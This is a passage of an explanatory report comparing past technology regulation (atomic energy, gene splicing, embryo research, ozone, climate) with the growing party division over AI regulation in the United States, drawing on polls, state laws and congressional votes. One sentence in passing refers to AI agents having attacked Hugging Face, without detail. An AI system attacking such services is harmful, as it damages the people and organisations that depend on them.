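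On 23 April the Commons rejected a ban by 364 votes to 193. Thatcher voted with the Labour leader Neil Kinnock and the left-winger Jeremy Corbyn. The losing side included the young Conservative William Hague, Labour's George Galloway, and the Northern Irish rivals Ian Paisley and John Hume. Supporters of a ban had only 45 fewer votes than in 1985, but opponents had 298 more. The result therefore probably owed more to members who had missed the earlier vote, or entered Parliament since, than to members changing their minds.

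Party leaders let their members decide for themselves, and a cross-party majority formed without a negotiated coalition. Leaving the decision to members was easier because neither party had built its programme around embryos, and because a British government controls most of Parliament's time and could guarantee a vote. An American Speaker who wanted to avoid dividing his own members would probably never schedule one.

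The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 wrote the 14-day limit into law and created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to license clinics and research. Parliament settled the central question of value and left decisions about individual projects to the regulator, which is roughly the division of labour that Tucker's conditions favour. *Ethics, Embryos and Evidence* (Hammond Browning, 2015) describes Warnock's report as the basis of the British legislation.

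The act has lasted 36 years. A ministerial order in December 2000 widened the permitted purposes of research, according to The Christian Institute's *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*. When Parliament updated the law in 2008, Warnock (2008) praised the Commons in *A victory for all humanity* for passing the new bill without amendment.

For most of that time, the limit placed almost no restriction on scientists, because nobody could keep an embryo alive for 14 days. The next few years will therefore test the rule's durability better than the first 25 did. Two teams came close to the limit in 2016. The HFEA has since recommended extending it, arguing that scientists can increasingly sustain embryos past 14 days and might learn something valuable by doing so. Its members considered the view that researchers should first learn more about the days they can already study, but decided that the case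 for an extension was stronger on balance. Ministers said in July 2025 that they had no current plans to change the law, according to Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo Experiments* (2025). The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, has been reviewing the rule, and the HFEA (2026) expected the council's report that autumn.

### Two unanimous votes in the Senate

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987 to halve CFC production. Ronald Reagan, who disliked most environmental regulation, supported the treaty, and in March 1988 the Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0.

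The Senate also voted unanimously in July 1997, when it passed a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, by 95 to 0. Negotiators were preparing to meet in Kyoto to write a treaty on greenhouse gases, and the resolution advised the president not to sign one that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would bind rich countries without also setting commitments for developing countries over the same period. Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway but never submitted it to the Senate.

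A broad cross-party majority can therefore stop a treaty as easily as it can approve one. The senators who voted unanimously for the 1997 resolution also had different aims. Some wanted no treaty at all, while others, including John Kerry, hoped the resolution would strengthen the American negotiators.

Governments have since strengthened the Montreal Protocol, turning the 50% cut into a phase-out in 1990 and later adding other chemicals. They can tighten limits on a chemical the treaty already covers without every country having to ratify the change, so the Senate did not have to vote each time the science improved. It did have to vote on an amendment covering refrigerants that warm the climate, which it approved in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. By then most of the opposition came from Republicans.

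### How American voters divided on climate

In 1997 Gallup found that Republicans and Democrats differed by only a few percentage points on whether the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 the gap was over 30 points. Congress also divided by party. A bill to cap emissions passed the House in 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour, but never reached a vote in the Senate. In 2022 Democrats used budget reconciliation to pass large subsidies for clean energy with no Republican votes. Republicans used the same procedure in 2025 to end many of those subsidies early, and no Democrat voted for the bill.

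Voters may have split over climate change because they took cues from politicians, since few people can check the science themselves. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) argues that such cues save voters effort but are often unreliable. The usual explanation is that Republican leaders and industry-funded sceptics taught Republican voters to doubt the science.

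*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) found that Democrats also contributed substantially, though unintentionally, to climate scepticism. Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and annually from 1986. They used software to measure how often news stories carried messages from each party, along with other possible influences. Changes in scepticism tended to come after messages from party leaders, especially Democrats, including among Republican voters. Their explanation is that Republicans saw Democrats demanding action on climate, concluded that it was a Democratic cause and moved the other way.

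Two trends that move together may both depend on something else. For example, Democrats talk about climate most when they are trying to pass a bill, which is also when the bill's opponents advertise most. To address this problem, Merkley and Stecula ran an experiment that varied the party cues shown to 3,000 Americans, and the results further supported their account. However, the participants came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so they were not a cross-section of the country, and the experiment measured reactions over minutes rather than years.

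In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) compared attitudes on the two subjects to separate the effect of party cues from a general distrust of science. Many American conservatives reject both evolution and climate science, but politicians argue much less about evolution. Tesler found that conservatives who followed the news closely were more sceptical about climate change than those who didn't, with no such difference on evolution, as we would expect if party cues matter. Opinion on warming also varied with what politicians were saying at different times and in different countries.

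The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank that often criticises the environmental movement, goes further, arguing that even mainstream conservative media gave a more mixed picture of climate science than critics assume, and that Republicans mostly heard about the danger from politicians they already disliked. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the industry was blameless. Democrats could hardly have argued for a law without speaking about it, and the backlash might have been smaller if Republican leaders had argued for one too, as some did until about 2008.

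Politicians react to events as well as shape opinion. *Time to Wake Up* (2021) analysed speeches about climate in Congress from 1996 to 2015 and found that the agenda followed news stories and outside events, "both for better and for worse". A study of cues can show how a disagreement spreads from leaders to voters, but is much less useful for explaining why the leaders disagreed.

### Costs, industries and visible harm

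The cost of substitutes probably explains more of the difference between ozone and climate than what the parties said. In 2007, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared official and academic estimates for the two treaties. The figures are in billions of dollars, and only the comparison within each row matters.

| Treaty | Estimated benefit to the United States | Estimated cost to the United States |
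|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 |

The estimate for Kyoto came from one economic model, and many economists would now put the damage from warming far higher. But the Montreal figures are so lopsided that even large errors would not change the conclusion. The same analysis estimated that the United States would have gained about $1,373 billion by cutting its CFCs even if no other country had joined, so an American senator could vote for the treaty without deciding whether to trust the Soviet Union. Byrd and Hagel's complaint about developing countries was much stronger, because cutting greenhouse gases was expensive and the benefit depended heavily on what other countries did.

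People's dislike of a proposed solution can also make them less likely to believe in the problem. In a 2014 experiment, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay told some Republicans that the answer to climate change was government regulation and others that it was the free market. In the first group, 22% accepted the scientists' forecast of warming, compared with 55% in the second.

Industry interests point in the same direction. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, fought regulation for a decade before supporting an international limit in 1986. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it had the laboratories to develop replacements and sell them at a higher price, whereas coal companies had no replacement to sell. Almost no industry existed to object when the rules for gene splicing and embryo research were written, and the government owned the atomic energy industry in 1946.

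Visible harm explains these cases less well. Hiroshima plainly pushed Congress to act faster in 1946. But gene splicing had harmed nobody when the NIH wrote its guidelines, and the objection to embryo research did not rest on accidents. The discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985 frightened the public, but scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused it when governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. The harm from heatwaves and floods has become much more visible since 1997, but American parties have moved further apart.

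These explanations overlap. Cheap substitutes allowed DuPont to change its position, which made it easier for Reagan to sign. His signature gave Republican voters a cue from their own side. On climate, party cues may have turned a dispute about money into one about identity, which would help explain why the split persisted even as solar and wind power became much cheaper.

### What five cases cannot prove

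People remember these cases because something dramatic happened in them, so they are not a fair sample of new technologies. Many others, such as the early commercial internet, got few special rules and do not appear in lists of precedents. Even a fair sample of five would be too small. If only four conditions mattered and each was either present or absent, they could combine in 16 ways, and five cases could cover at most five.

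The cases also differ in timing. Lawmakers settled the first four by 1990, when American parties were less polarised on almost everything. The main fights over climate came later, so the issue might have split the parties regardless of what addressing it cost or who spoke about it.

Comparing one technology across countries can help with some of these problems. American politicians faced the same questions about embryo research as British ones but never held a free vote on a national limit. Since 1996 Congress has banned federal funding for research that destroys embryos, through a clause it renews every year in a spending bill, but private laboratories face no federal time limit. American law is therefore stricter than Britain's for scientists who depend on public money and looser for everybody else, and both countries' arrangements have lasted for decades. Political institutions shaped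 the rules, but even in this comparison the countries also differed in religion and the politics of abortion.

Britain's parties agreed on climate for much longer than America's did. Only a handful of MPs opposed the Climate Change Act of 2008, which set binding targets for emissions. Yet the Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch promised in October 2025 to repeal it. Nearly unanimous support at the start had kept the act largely free of party conflict for 17 years, but did not guarantee that this would continue.

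### How AI differs

A university could splice genes with equipment it mostly already had, whereas training a frontier AI model is so expensive that only a few large companies can do it. Regulators would therefore find AI developers easier to track than biologists were, but each company has a lot to lose from a rule and plenty of money to fight it. Regulators lose this advantage once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, because copying it costs almost nothing.

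AI also moves faster. Embryo research advanced in the six years between Warnock's report and the 1990 act, but the 14-day limit remained sensible. Six years before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, the best language models could write a passable article but often failed at simple arithmetic. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act within a year of Hiroshima, so legislatures can keep up when they treat a subject as an emergency. But that act dealt mainly with who would own and control the technology, a question that did not change while Congress debated it.

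Private ownership may be the most important difference. The American government could choose who controlled atomic energy because it had funded nearly all of its development. The NIH could govern gene splicing without a statute because universities needed its grants. Neither method would work on companies that raise their own money and own their models. Government contracts give officials some influence, but a developer can turn down a contract if it finds the conditions too burdensome.

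CFCs are the closest match to AI on ownership, since a few private companies made a profitable product that endangered everybody. DuPont accepted limits once it expected to sell substitutes. An AI developer might do the same if safer models earned as much as riskier ones, or if the limits applied equally to its rivals. For now, the obvious alternative to releasing a model that fails its tests is to delay it, which earns the developer nothing.

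### The five cases side by side

| Case | Who decided | How far the parties divided | What was enacted | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1945–46 | Congress and the president, after a campaign by scientists | Little; Democrats sponsored both rival bills | Atomic Energy Act, with a civilian commission, a government monopoly and strict secrecy | Monopoly for 8 years, commission for 28; civilian control continues |
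| Gene splicing, 1974–78 | Scientists, then the NIH; the city council in Cambridge | Little; Democrats in Congress disagreed with one another | No federal statute; NIH guidelines and some local ordinances | Guidelines still apply, in a much looser form |
| Embryo research in Britain, 1982–90 | An appointed committee proposed, and Parliament decided on free votes | Both main parties split internally | 1990 act, with a 14-day limit and a licensing authority | 36 years so far, with wider research purposes |
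| Ozone, 1987–88 | The president's negotiators and the Senate | Not at all in the vote, 83–0 | Montreal Protocol | Still in force, and stricter than at first |
| Climate in the United States, from 1997 | The Senate at first, later whichever party held power | United in 1997, 95–0; almost completely divided by 2022 | A non-binding resolution against Kyoto's terms; clean energy subsidies in 2022 | Kyoto never reached the Senate; Congress cut many of the subsidies after 3 years |

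## How AI became a party issue in the United States

When AI first became a political subject, neither American party had a position to defend, so the issue resembled ozone depletion more than climate change. Members of both parties founded an AI caucus in the House in 2017 and another in the Senate in 2019. In 2024 House leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, and all 24 backed its 85 recommendations. Don Beyer, one of the Democrats, told the news site NOTUS that there had been "a real bipartisan push to do something". Two years later, most Republicans in Congress favoured AI and light regulation, while most Democrats wanted more safeguards.

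### State legislators before ChatGPT

The most detailed study of the early period, *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026), examines state legislatures through a survey and case studies. The survey went by email to 7,355 legislators in December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Only 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

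Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed that AI needed attention. Among all respondents, 65% wanted to start regulating now rather than wait. 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose the statement that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern over the statement that its benefits were tremendous and its risks manageable.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about what government should do. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred that government monitor companies without imposing binding rules. The parties also split over some uses of AI, such as policing, where 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. They differed little over self-driving cars, where the figures were 28% and 31%.

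Legislators who answer an email about AI are probably more interested in it than those who don't. The sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap of up to about 17 points could be due to chance. The parties may therefore differ modestly on risk even though they appear to agree, but the gaps on policing and formal regulation are too wide to dismiss as chance.

### Four triggers

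Jacobson and colleagues argue that four features of a proposal can divide the parties. The first is how supporters define the problem, since a bill presented as a response to secrecy may divide legislators less than one presented as a response to racism. The second is the policy tool, such as a duty to tell customers about an algorithm or a ban on using it. The third is which stakeholders testify, because Republicans give more weight to companies and tend to distrust some of the groups Democrats listen to. The fourth is the policy area, or "subsystem", which has its own experts, lobbyists and long-running disputes.

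AI could fit into many policy areas, so a bill's supporters had some choice about which area to put it in. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". A rule on facial recognition, for example, could be about policing, which the parties had fought over for decades, or about schools or privacy.

Idaho's HB 118, for example, passed in 2019, regulates software that some courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit a crime or miss a hearing if released before trial. Reformers hoped these estimates would reduce the use of cash bail. That threatened the companies that insure bail, and the head of their trade group, the American Bail Coalition, helped draft the bill.

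The bill's sponsor, Greg Chaney, was a Republican. His original bill required proof that a software tool was free of bias, and supporters told a House committee that such tools could bring racial bias into the courts. One committee member replied that the tools did not consider race or nationality. A representative of Idaho's criminal defence lawyers called the bill a "solution in search of a problem" and said the bail system itself was unfair.

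Chaney and the bail lobbyist, Jeff Clayton, then changed their argument, saying the main problem was secrecy because nobody could see how much weight the software gave each factor. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union also described a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions. Some of the bill's opponents became interested because the subject was now the government's use of software on anybody, rather than the treatment of people accused of crimes.

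The committee narrowly approved the bill, and Chaney agreed to amend it. The new version no longer required proof that a tool was unbiased, but it let the public inspect all the documents behind a tool, with no exception for trade secrets. The legislature passed it unanimously. Supporters had won over their opponents partly by giving up the requirement on bias, the harm they had first set out to address. An industry protecting its own business had also helped them.

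### Colorado, Illinois and the limits of the cases

In 2021 Colorado's Democrats passed a law against discrimination by insurers' algorithms, and every Republican opposed it. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified in favour. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the bill or wanted it drastically changed, and no academics testified. A year later, Republicans split over a law restricting facial recognition in schools and policing, and some who had opposed the insurance law voted for it. Six academics supported the facial recognition law, and only two witnesses opposed it.

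The policy tools used can't explain why Republicans objected more to the insurance law than to the facial recognition law. Republicans who mainly disliked strict rules should have objected less to the insurance law, which required companies to test their own systems and report the results but had no enforcement, than to the facial recognition law, which paused purchases. But the two laws also differed in the problem they addressed, the witnesses and the policy area, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

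Race may explain much of the party conflict over AI. In 2019 both parties in Illinois supported a law requiring employers to tell job applicants if AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that required certain employers to report applicants' race. Race was also central to Colorado's insurance fight and to the part of the Idaho bill that Chaney dropped. The evidence for four separate triggers may therefore largely reflect the effect of race.

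Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law. Their sample excludes bills that failed because the parties fought over them, so it probably understates how often AI divided legislators even then.

### What changed

The study calls some of the early agreement a "pseudo-consensus". A Democrat could support a disclosure rule as a first step towards stricter regulation, while a Republican could support the same rule hoping it would be enough. The agreement weakened once Democrats asked for stricter rules. Developers also learned to lobby state legislatures, where their early efforts had been scattered.

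Presidential politics then gave each party a position on AI. Biden's 2023 order made federal oversight of AI a Democratic policy, and the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Technology executives had attended Trump's inauguration the month before. Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society told NOTUS that their attendance made them easy enemies for Democrats who wanted to oppose everything the administration did.

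### Sorting 256 members of Congress

In June 2026, Anusha Mathur of NOTUS rated the views on AI of 256 senators and representatives, based on their public statements and the bills they had sponsored. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and fewer than 15% were critical. Nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical, and fewer than 15% were positive. She rated the rest as mixed.

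Mathur describes her method as "inherently subjective". She emailed every member to check her classifications. Ten gave interviews, 38 sent statements, and she changed some classifications in response. She had too little evidence to classify about half of Congress, and those members may have weaker opinions than the ones who had spoken or sponsored bills.

The categories also combine different questions. Sponsoring a bill to protect state AI laws generally counted as critical, while calling for faster permits for AI infrastructure counted as positive. A member could want both strict safety tests and more power stations without contradiction. The database is therefore better evidence of party differences over regulation than over the technology.

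A dozen Democrats moved from critical to mixed, many after their staff wrote or called to say that "critical" was too simple. Without those changes, almost 70% of the Democrats would have been listed as critical, a split about as lopsided as the Republicans'. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to have its member listed as very positive. Democrats may have been keeping their options open because of donations from the industry, worries about China, or a sincere belief that AI has large benefits.

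### What voters think

Voters were much less divided about whether AI was worrying. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of each party felt more concerned than excited. More Republicans than Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Pew did not ask here whether people wanted regulation, although the headline reads "views on regulation differ". Pew asked the question about trust two months after Trump took office, so many people may have been judging his administration.

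*One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports a newer AP-NORC poll in which about 60% of Americans, including most supporters of each party, wanted to limit the number of new data centres. AP published the results in September, but the interviews took place in July, before Amodei's essay and most of the reporting on the Hugging Face attack. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which most people in both parties also opposed having a data centre in their community.

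| Question | Interviews | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| Trust the United States to regulate AI effectively | March 2025 | 36% | 54% |
| Trust the European Union to regulate AI effectively | March 2025 | 54% | 33% |
| Very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment | July 2026 | About two-thirds | About 40% |
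| Want to require data centres to use clean energy | July 2026 | About 80% | 56% |
| Oppose a data centre in their community | August 2026 | 76% | 52% |

Majorities in both parties take the same side on data centres, but the parties are still far apart. People who oppose a data centre also don't necessarily fear AI. When asked in August to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment and only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry.

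A CNBC poll from October measured support for AI development and for local data centres separately. According to a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 55% of people who identified with Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% favoured a pause. Only 29% would support a data centre within 10 miles of home.

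### Why politicians can divide when voters don't

A politician loses little by ignoring an opinion that changes few votes. Suppose a Republican wins a House seat by 55,000 votes to 45,000, and that 52% of his voters, or 28,600 people, oppose a local data centre. If one in 20 of them switches to the Democrat over it, he still wins, by 7,140 votes instead of 10,000. Angering his party's leaders or donors could be riskier, since they can support a rival in the primary.

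Voters can also agree that something is wrong but disagree about who should fix it. In Anderson and Bishop's figures, Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned about AI but trusted different governments to regulate it. Politicians in each party can then claim to share the public's worry while proposing opposite remedies.

Voters may later follow their party's leaders on AI, as many Americans did on climate after 1997. Pew surveys show that opinion has shifted since 2021, but not clearly in response to Trump. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, under a Democratic president, and rose only five more points by 2025. Republican concern fell nine points between 2023 and 2025, which fits better with Republicans taking cues from Trump.

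### How questions and sponsors affect the numbers

Depending on the question, polls can make AI look either decisive or irrelevant to voters. *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (The Blaze, 2026) reports that 39% of voters in CNN's exit poll named the economy as their top concern and 32% named democracy. Immigration, health care, foreign policy and crime made up the rest, so AI was apparently not an option. By contrast, asking voters directly whether AI was a major factor invites them to say yes, even if they hadn't been thinking about it.

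Question wording can also create a party gap. Jacobson and colleagues' survey of legislators found a wide party gap on predictive policing and almost none on self-driving cars. But while the question on cars mentioned malfunctions and hacking, the one on policing reminded legislators of an existing fight between the parties by mentioning civil rights groups' claim that predictive software increases arrests in minority neighbourhoods.

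Poll sponsors choose the questions, the people to interview and whether to publish the results. After the midterms, the advocacy group Climate Power promoted a Hart Research poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). The figure may be accurate, but Climate Power might not have publicised an unfavourable one. The industry has the same incentive to withhold unfavourable results from polls it pays for.

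### Factions among Republicans

Industry allies want few new rules and fast construction. Representative Tom McClintock told NOTUS that the less government is involved, the better. A super PAC called Leading the Future, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, had more than $100 million to promote this view in both parties.

Populists see the same companies as a threat to children, workers and local communities. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* describes how two Republicans reacted differently after a Los Angeles court found Meta and YouTube liable for making their products addictive. Senator Josh Hawley wanted Congress to ban AI chatbots for minors, while Representative Kat Cammack played down the verdict's importance. In *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) quotes a conservative family policy researcher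 who blamed Trump's unpopular AI policy on David Sacks, an adviser who he said represented "Big Tech".

Some populists also defend states' rights. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative, opposed blocking state AI laws because she thought states should be able to regulate AI, or anything else, for their own benefit. This argument appeals to conservatives who aren't particularly afraid of AI.

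Rivalry with China can be an argument both for leaving American AI developers alone and for regulating their chip suppliers. National-security conservatives agree with the industry that America must stay ahead of China, but some want to regulate chip sales. In 2025 the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren sponsored a bill to make chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Nvidia opposed the bill. That December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in November 2026 that Congress might restrict chip exports before its new members took office.

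### Factions among Democrats

Democrats disagree mainly about how far to restrict AI. Representatives Greg Casar and Ro Khanna have joined Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, in seeking a ban on superintelligence. Abdul El-Sayed, whom Michigan elected to the Senate in November, wants to ban both superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable successors.

Others prefer narrower rules. Senator Mark Warner wants a federal process for testing models, and Representative Josh Gottheimer wants security standards for AI agents. Representative Ted Lieu would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. When Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new data centres, Warner called the idea "idiocy", according to Axios.

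These disagreements mattered less while Democrats were in the minority and could all oppose Trump. From January they will have to choose which bills to bring to a vote. The narrower proposals have a better chance of becoming law while Trump is president. Democrats who want a ban could still use a vote on it to show supporters where each member stands.

### How much the president matters

Members of both parties say Trump has had a large effect on Congress. The Democrat Seth Magaziner told NOTUS that Trump's hands-off approach "really set things back". The Republican Vince Fong called the president's leadership critical. Each had a partisan reason to say so, but their shared view is plausible given Lee's finding that the parties divide over an issue when the president takes a position on it.

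Trump did not start the division, however. The fights in Colorado and Illinois were in 2021, when Biden was president and AI was still obscure. Republicans have also defied Trump on AI. In 2025 his administration wanted to block state AI laws, and all but one Republican senator voted against doing so. During the 2026 campaign, many Republican candidates distanced themselves from unrestricted data centre construction while Trump praised it.

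Trump's influence could also lead Republicans in Congress to support AI oversight. The White House issued an order on oversight about a week before NOTUS published its database, and in September Trump signed the accord with the companies. If Republicans in Congress are following him rather than acting on conviction, their position should change with his. His support would probably persuade few Democrats to trust a bill, however.

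### What the midterm exit polls can show

Exit polls leave little doubt that voters disliked data centres. In NBC's exit poll, 76% said they would oppose a new one in their community, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. They report that 23% called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Crowell & Moring gives the same 56% total but describes the question as being about "AI and data centers". If Nazzaro and Frazin describe the question more accurately, it did not measure concern about AI models.

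The polls also do not show that the issue changed many votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed a local data centre and still voted Republican. Only about 6% of Republican voters chose a Democrat, compared with 5% in 2024, according to The National Memo's *Poll* (2026). More of Trump's 2024 voters than Harris's stayed home. AI may have contributed to that, but exit polls cannot show whether it did because they only cover people who voted.

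In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats even after adjusting for party, ideology and demographic differences. The adjustment makes this better evidence than a simple comparison, but causation could run in either direction. People who had already decided to vote Democratic may have turned against data centres because Democratic candidates were campaigning against them.

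Individual races are just as hard to interpret. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. Governor Greg Abbott had promoted Texas as the centre of AI development. He later said the state would stop issuing permits for data centres, but he still lost. Voters may have distrusted his change of position, or they may have been voting on prices and Trump. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that well-funded groups supporting AI struggled to turn their spending into victories, but a bad year for the president's party would have made that difficult whatever voters thought of AI.

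Ballot measures provide more direct evidence, because people voted on the issue itself. Voters approved 40 of the 41 measures that Talking Points Memo counts as limits on data centres, although one of them, in Kansas, banned a type of battery storage. Campaigners probably chose places where they expected to win, so the results exaggerate national support. The measures also meant that Republican voters could support a moratorium on data centres and still vote for their party's candidates on the same ballot.

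## Which AI laws have passed, and with whose votes

A local ballot measure on data centres needs only a majority of the people who vote on it, but a federal AI bill has to pass both chambers of Congress and avoid or survive a presidential veto, which usually takes votes from both parties. *The Limits of Party* (Curry and Lee, 2020) measures how often a majority party gets what it wants in Congress and how often it does so alone. Lee had earlier studied how presidents split the Senate.

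### How often majorities win alone

Curry and Lee examined whether today's disciplined parties pass more of their programmes than the looser parties of the 1980s did. For each Congress from 1985 onwards, they listed the majority party's goals, using the opening speeches of the Speaker and the Senate majority leader and the low bill numbers that each chamber reserves for its leaders. They used press coverage to judge whether the party got most, some or none of what it wanted.

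*Non-Party Government*, an article by Curry and Lee that preceded the book, reported results for 254 priorities up to 2016. Majorities got nothing on 124 (49%), some of what they wanted on 80, and most of it on 50 (20%). Only ten of those 50 successes (4% of all the priorities) came despite opposition from most of the minority party in both chambers and without support from any of its top leaders. The Affordable Care Act was one of the ten.

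Nine of those ten victories came when one party held the presidency and both chambers. The tenth was a budget rule that did not need a president's signature. So in 32 years no majority won this kind of victory on a law that a president of the other party had to sign. In 86% of the cases where a majority got at least some of what it wanted, one or more of the minority's top leaders supported the law.

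The book adds two more years, for a total of 265 priorities. *Unified or divided government?* (Curry and Lee 2020) reports that parties failed outright on 43% of their priorities when they controlled the whole government and on 49% when they did not. Under divided government, 60% of successes came after the majority had dropped the more controversial parts of its proposal. A Republican aide told Curry and Lee that members "tend to go in groups", which makes it hard to win exactly the number of votes a bill needs. Leaders therefore tend to bargain with the other party's leaders and end up with either a large majority or no law.

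These figures count a compromise as a success even if it gives a party only a small part of what it wanted. The data also end before 2021, so they leave out the very large budget laws that majorities passed in 2021, 2022 and 2025 without any votes from the other party. Those laws used a procedure that is mostly unavailable for AI safety rules. The ten party victories are further counterexamples to the strong version of the dependence claim, but the claim still describes well what normally happens in Congress.

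### Two lopsided votes

The clearest federal success on AI so far is the Take It Down Act of 2025. It makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated fakes, without their consent, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored it. The Senate passed it without a recorded vote, the House passed it 409 to 2, and Trump signed it that May.

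Trump and his wife had promoted the bill, so based on Lee's research we would expect more Democrats to have opposed it. They may have supported it because Klobuchar had sponsored it since 2024, before Trump took it up. The victims were also easy to sympathise with, and large technology companies supported the bill. Free-speech groups warned that platforms would delete lawful posts to be safe, but they persuaded few members. The law applies to people who publish images and the platforms that host them. It does not require frontier developers to test anything, so the 409 votes are weak evidence of how members would vote on a rule that did.

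The other lopsided vote stopped a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. House Republicans had put the ban into a long tax and spending bill, which the House passed by 215 votes to 214 in May 2025. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in it and would otherwise have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

In the Senate, Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money so that it would fit the budget procedure. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, the opponents included state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans. One of those Republicans was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She agreed on a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it and proposed removing the ban. The Senate voted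 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July.

That result exaggerates the opposition. Cruz voted to remove his own measure because it was already certain to fail and he had nothing to gain by defending it. A vote two days earlier, while the deal with Blackburn was still in place, would probably have been close.

### Why a coalition that can block may not be able to build

Procedure explains some of the difference. Opponents of the moratorium needed a simple majority in one chamber to remove a clause from a bill. Supporters of a new AI law need 60 senators, a majority of the House, and either the president's approval or two-thirds of both chambers.

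The opponents also did not have to agree on anything else. Suppose that 40 senators want strict federal rules, 20 want to leave AI to the states, and 40 want light federal rules that replace state laws. A moratorium with no federal rules gets 40 votes, because the other 60 senators oppose it for different reasons. A strict federal bill and a light one also get 40 votes each, so all three proposals fail, although 80 senators want some kind of federal law.

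A compromise could win those 80 votes if both large groups preferred it to the present situation. Some people in those groups might still refuse because they expect a better deal after the next election. They might also value the present situation differently. If California and New York are already regulating the largest developers, people who want strict rules lose less by waiting, while companies that dislike those state laws have a reason to compromise. State laws therefore give their supporters bargaining power in Congress, which helps explain why the Trump administration tried so hard to remove them.

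### Executive Order 14365

In November 2025 Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, and again gave up for lack of votes. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which uses lawsuits, federal money and agency action to pursue much the same aim without a vote in Congress.

The order suggests that the Justice Department's task force argue in court that state AI laws interfere with commerce between states or conflict with existing federal rules. The second argument is hard to make while Congress has passed hardly any rules for AI developers. The money comes from a broadband programme that had around $20 billion left over after states planned their networks, so a state that expected a large share could lose it.

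The order also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws. In July 2026 the commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement. The draft called a law like Colorado's "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", according to Broadband Breakfast. A policy statement does not bind judges, but it could discourage a state from enforcing its law or help a company sue.

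The order also required Trump's advisers to draft a law for Congress that would leave alone state laws on child safety, data centres and governments' own use of AI. The White House published its proposal in March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". By asking Congress for a statute, the administration tacitly accepted that the order was not enough on its own.

### What the states passed

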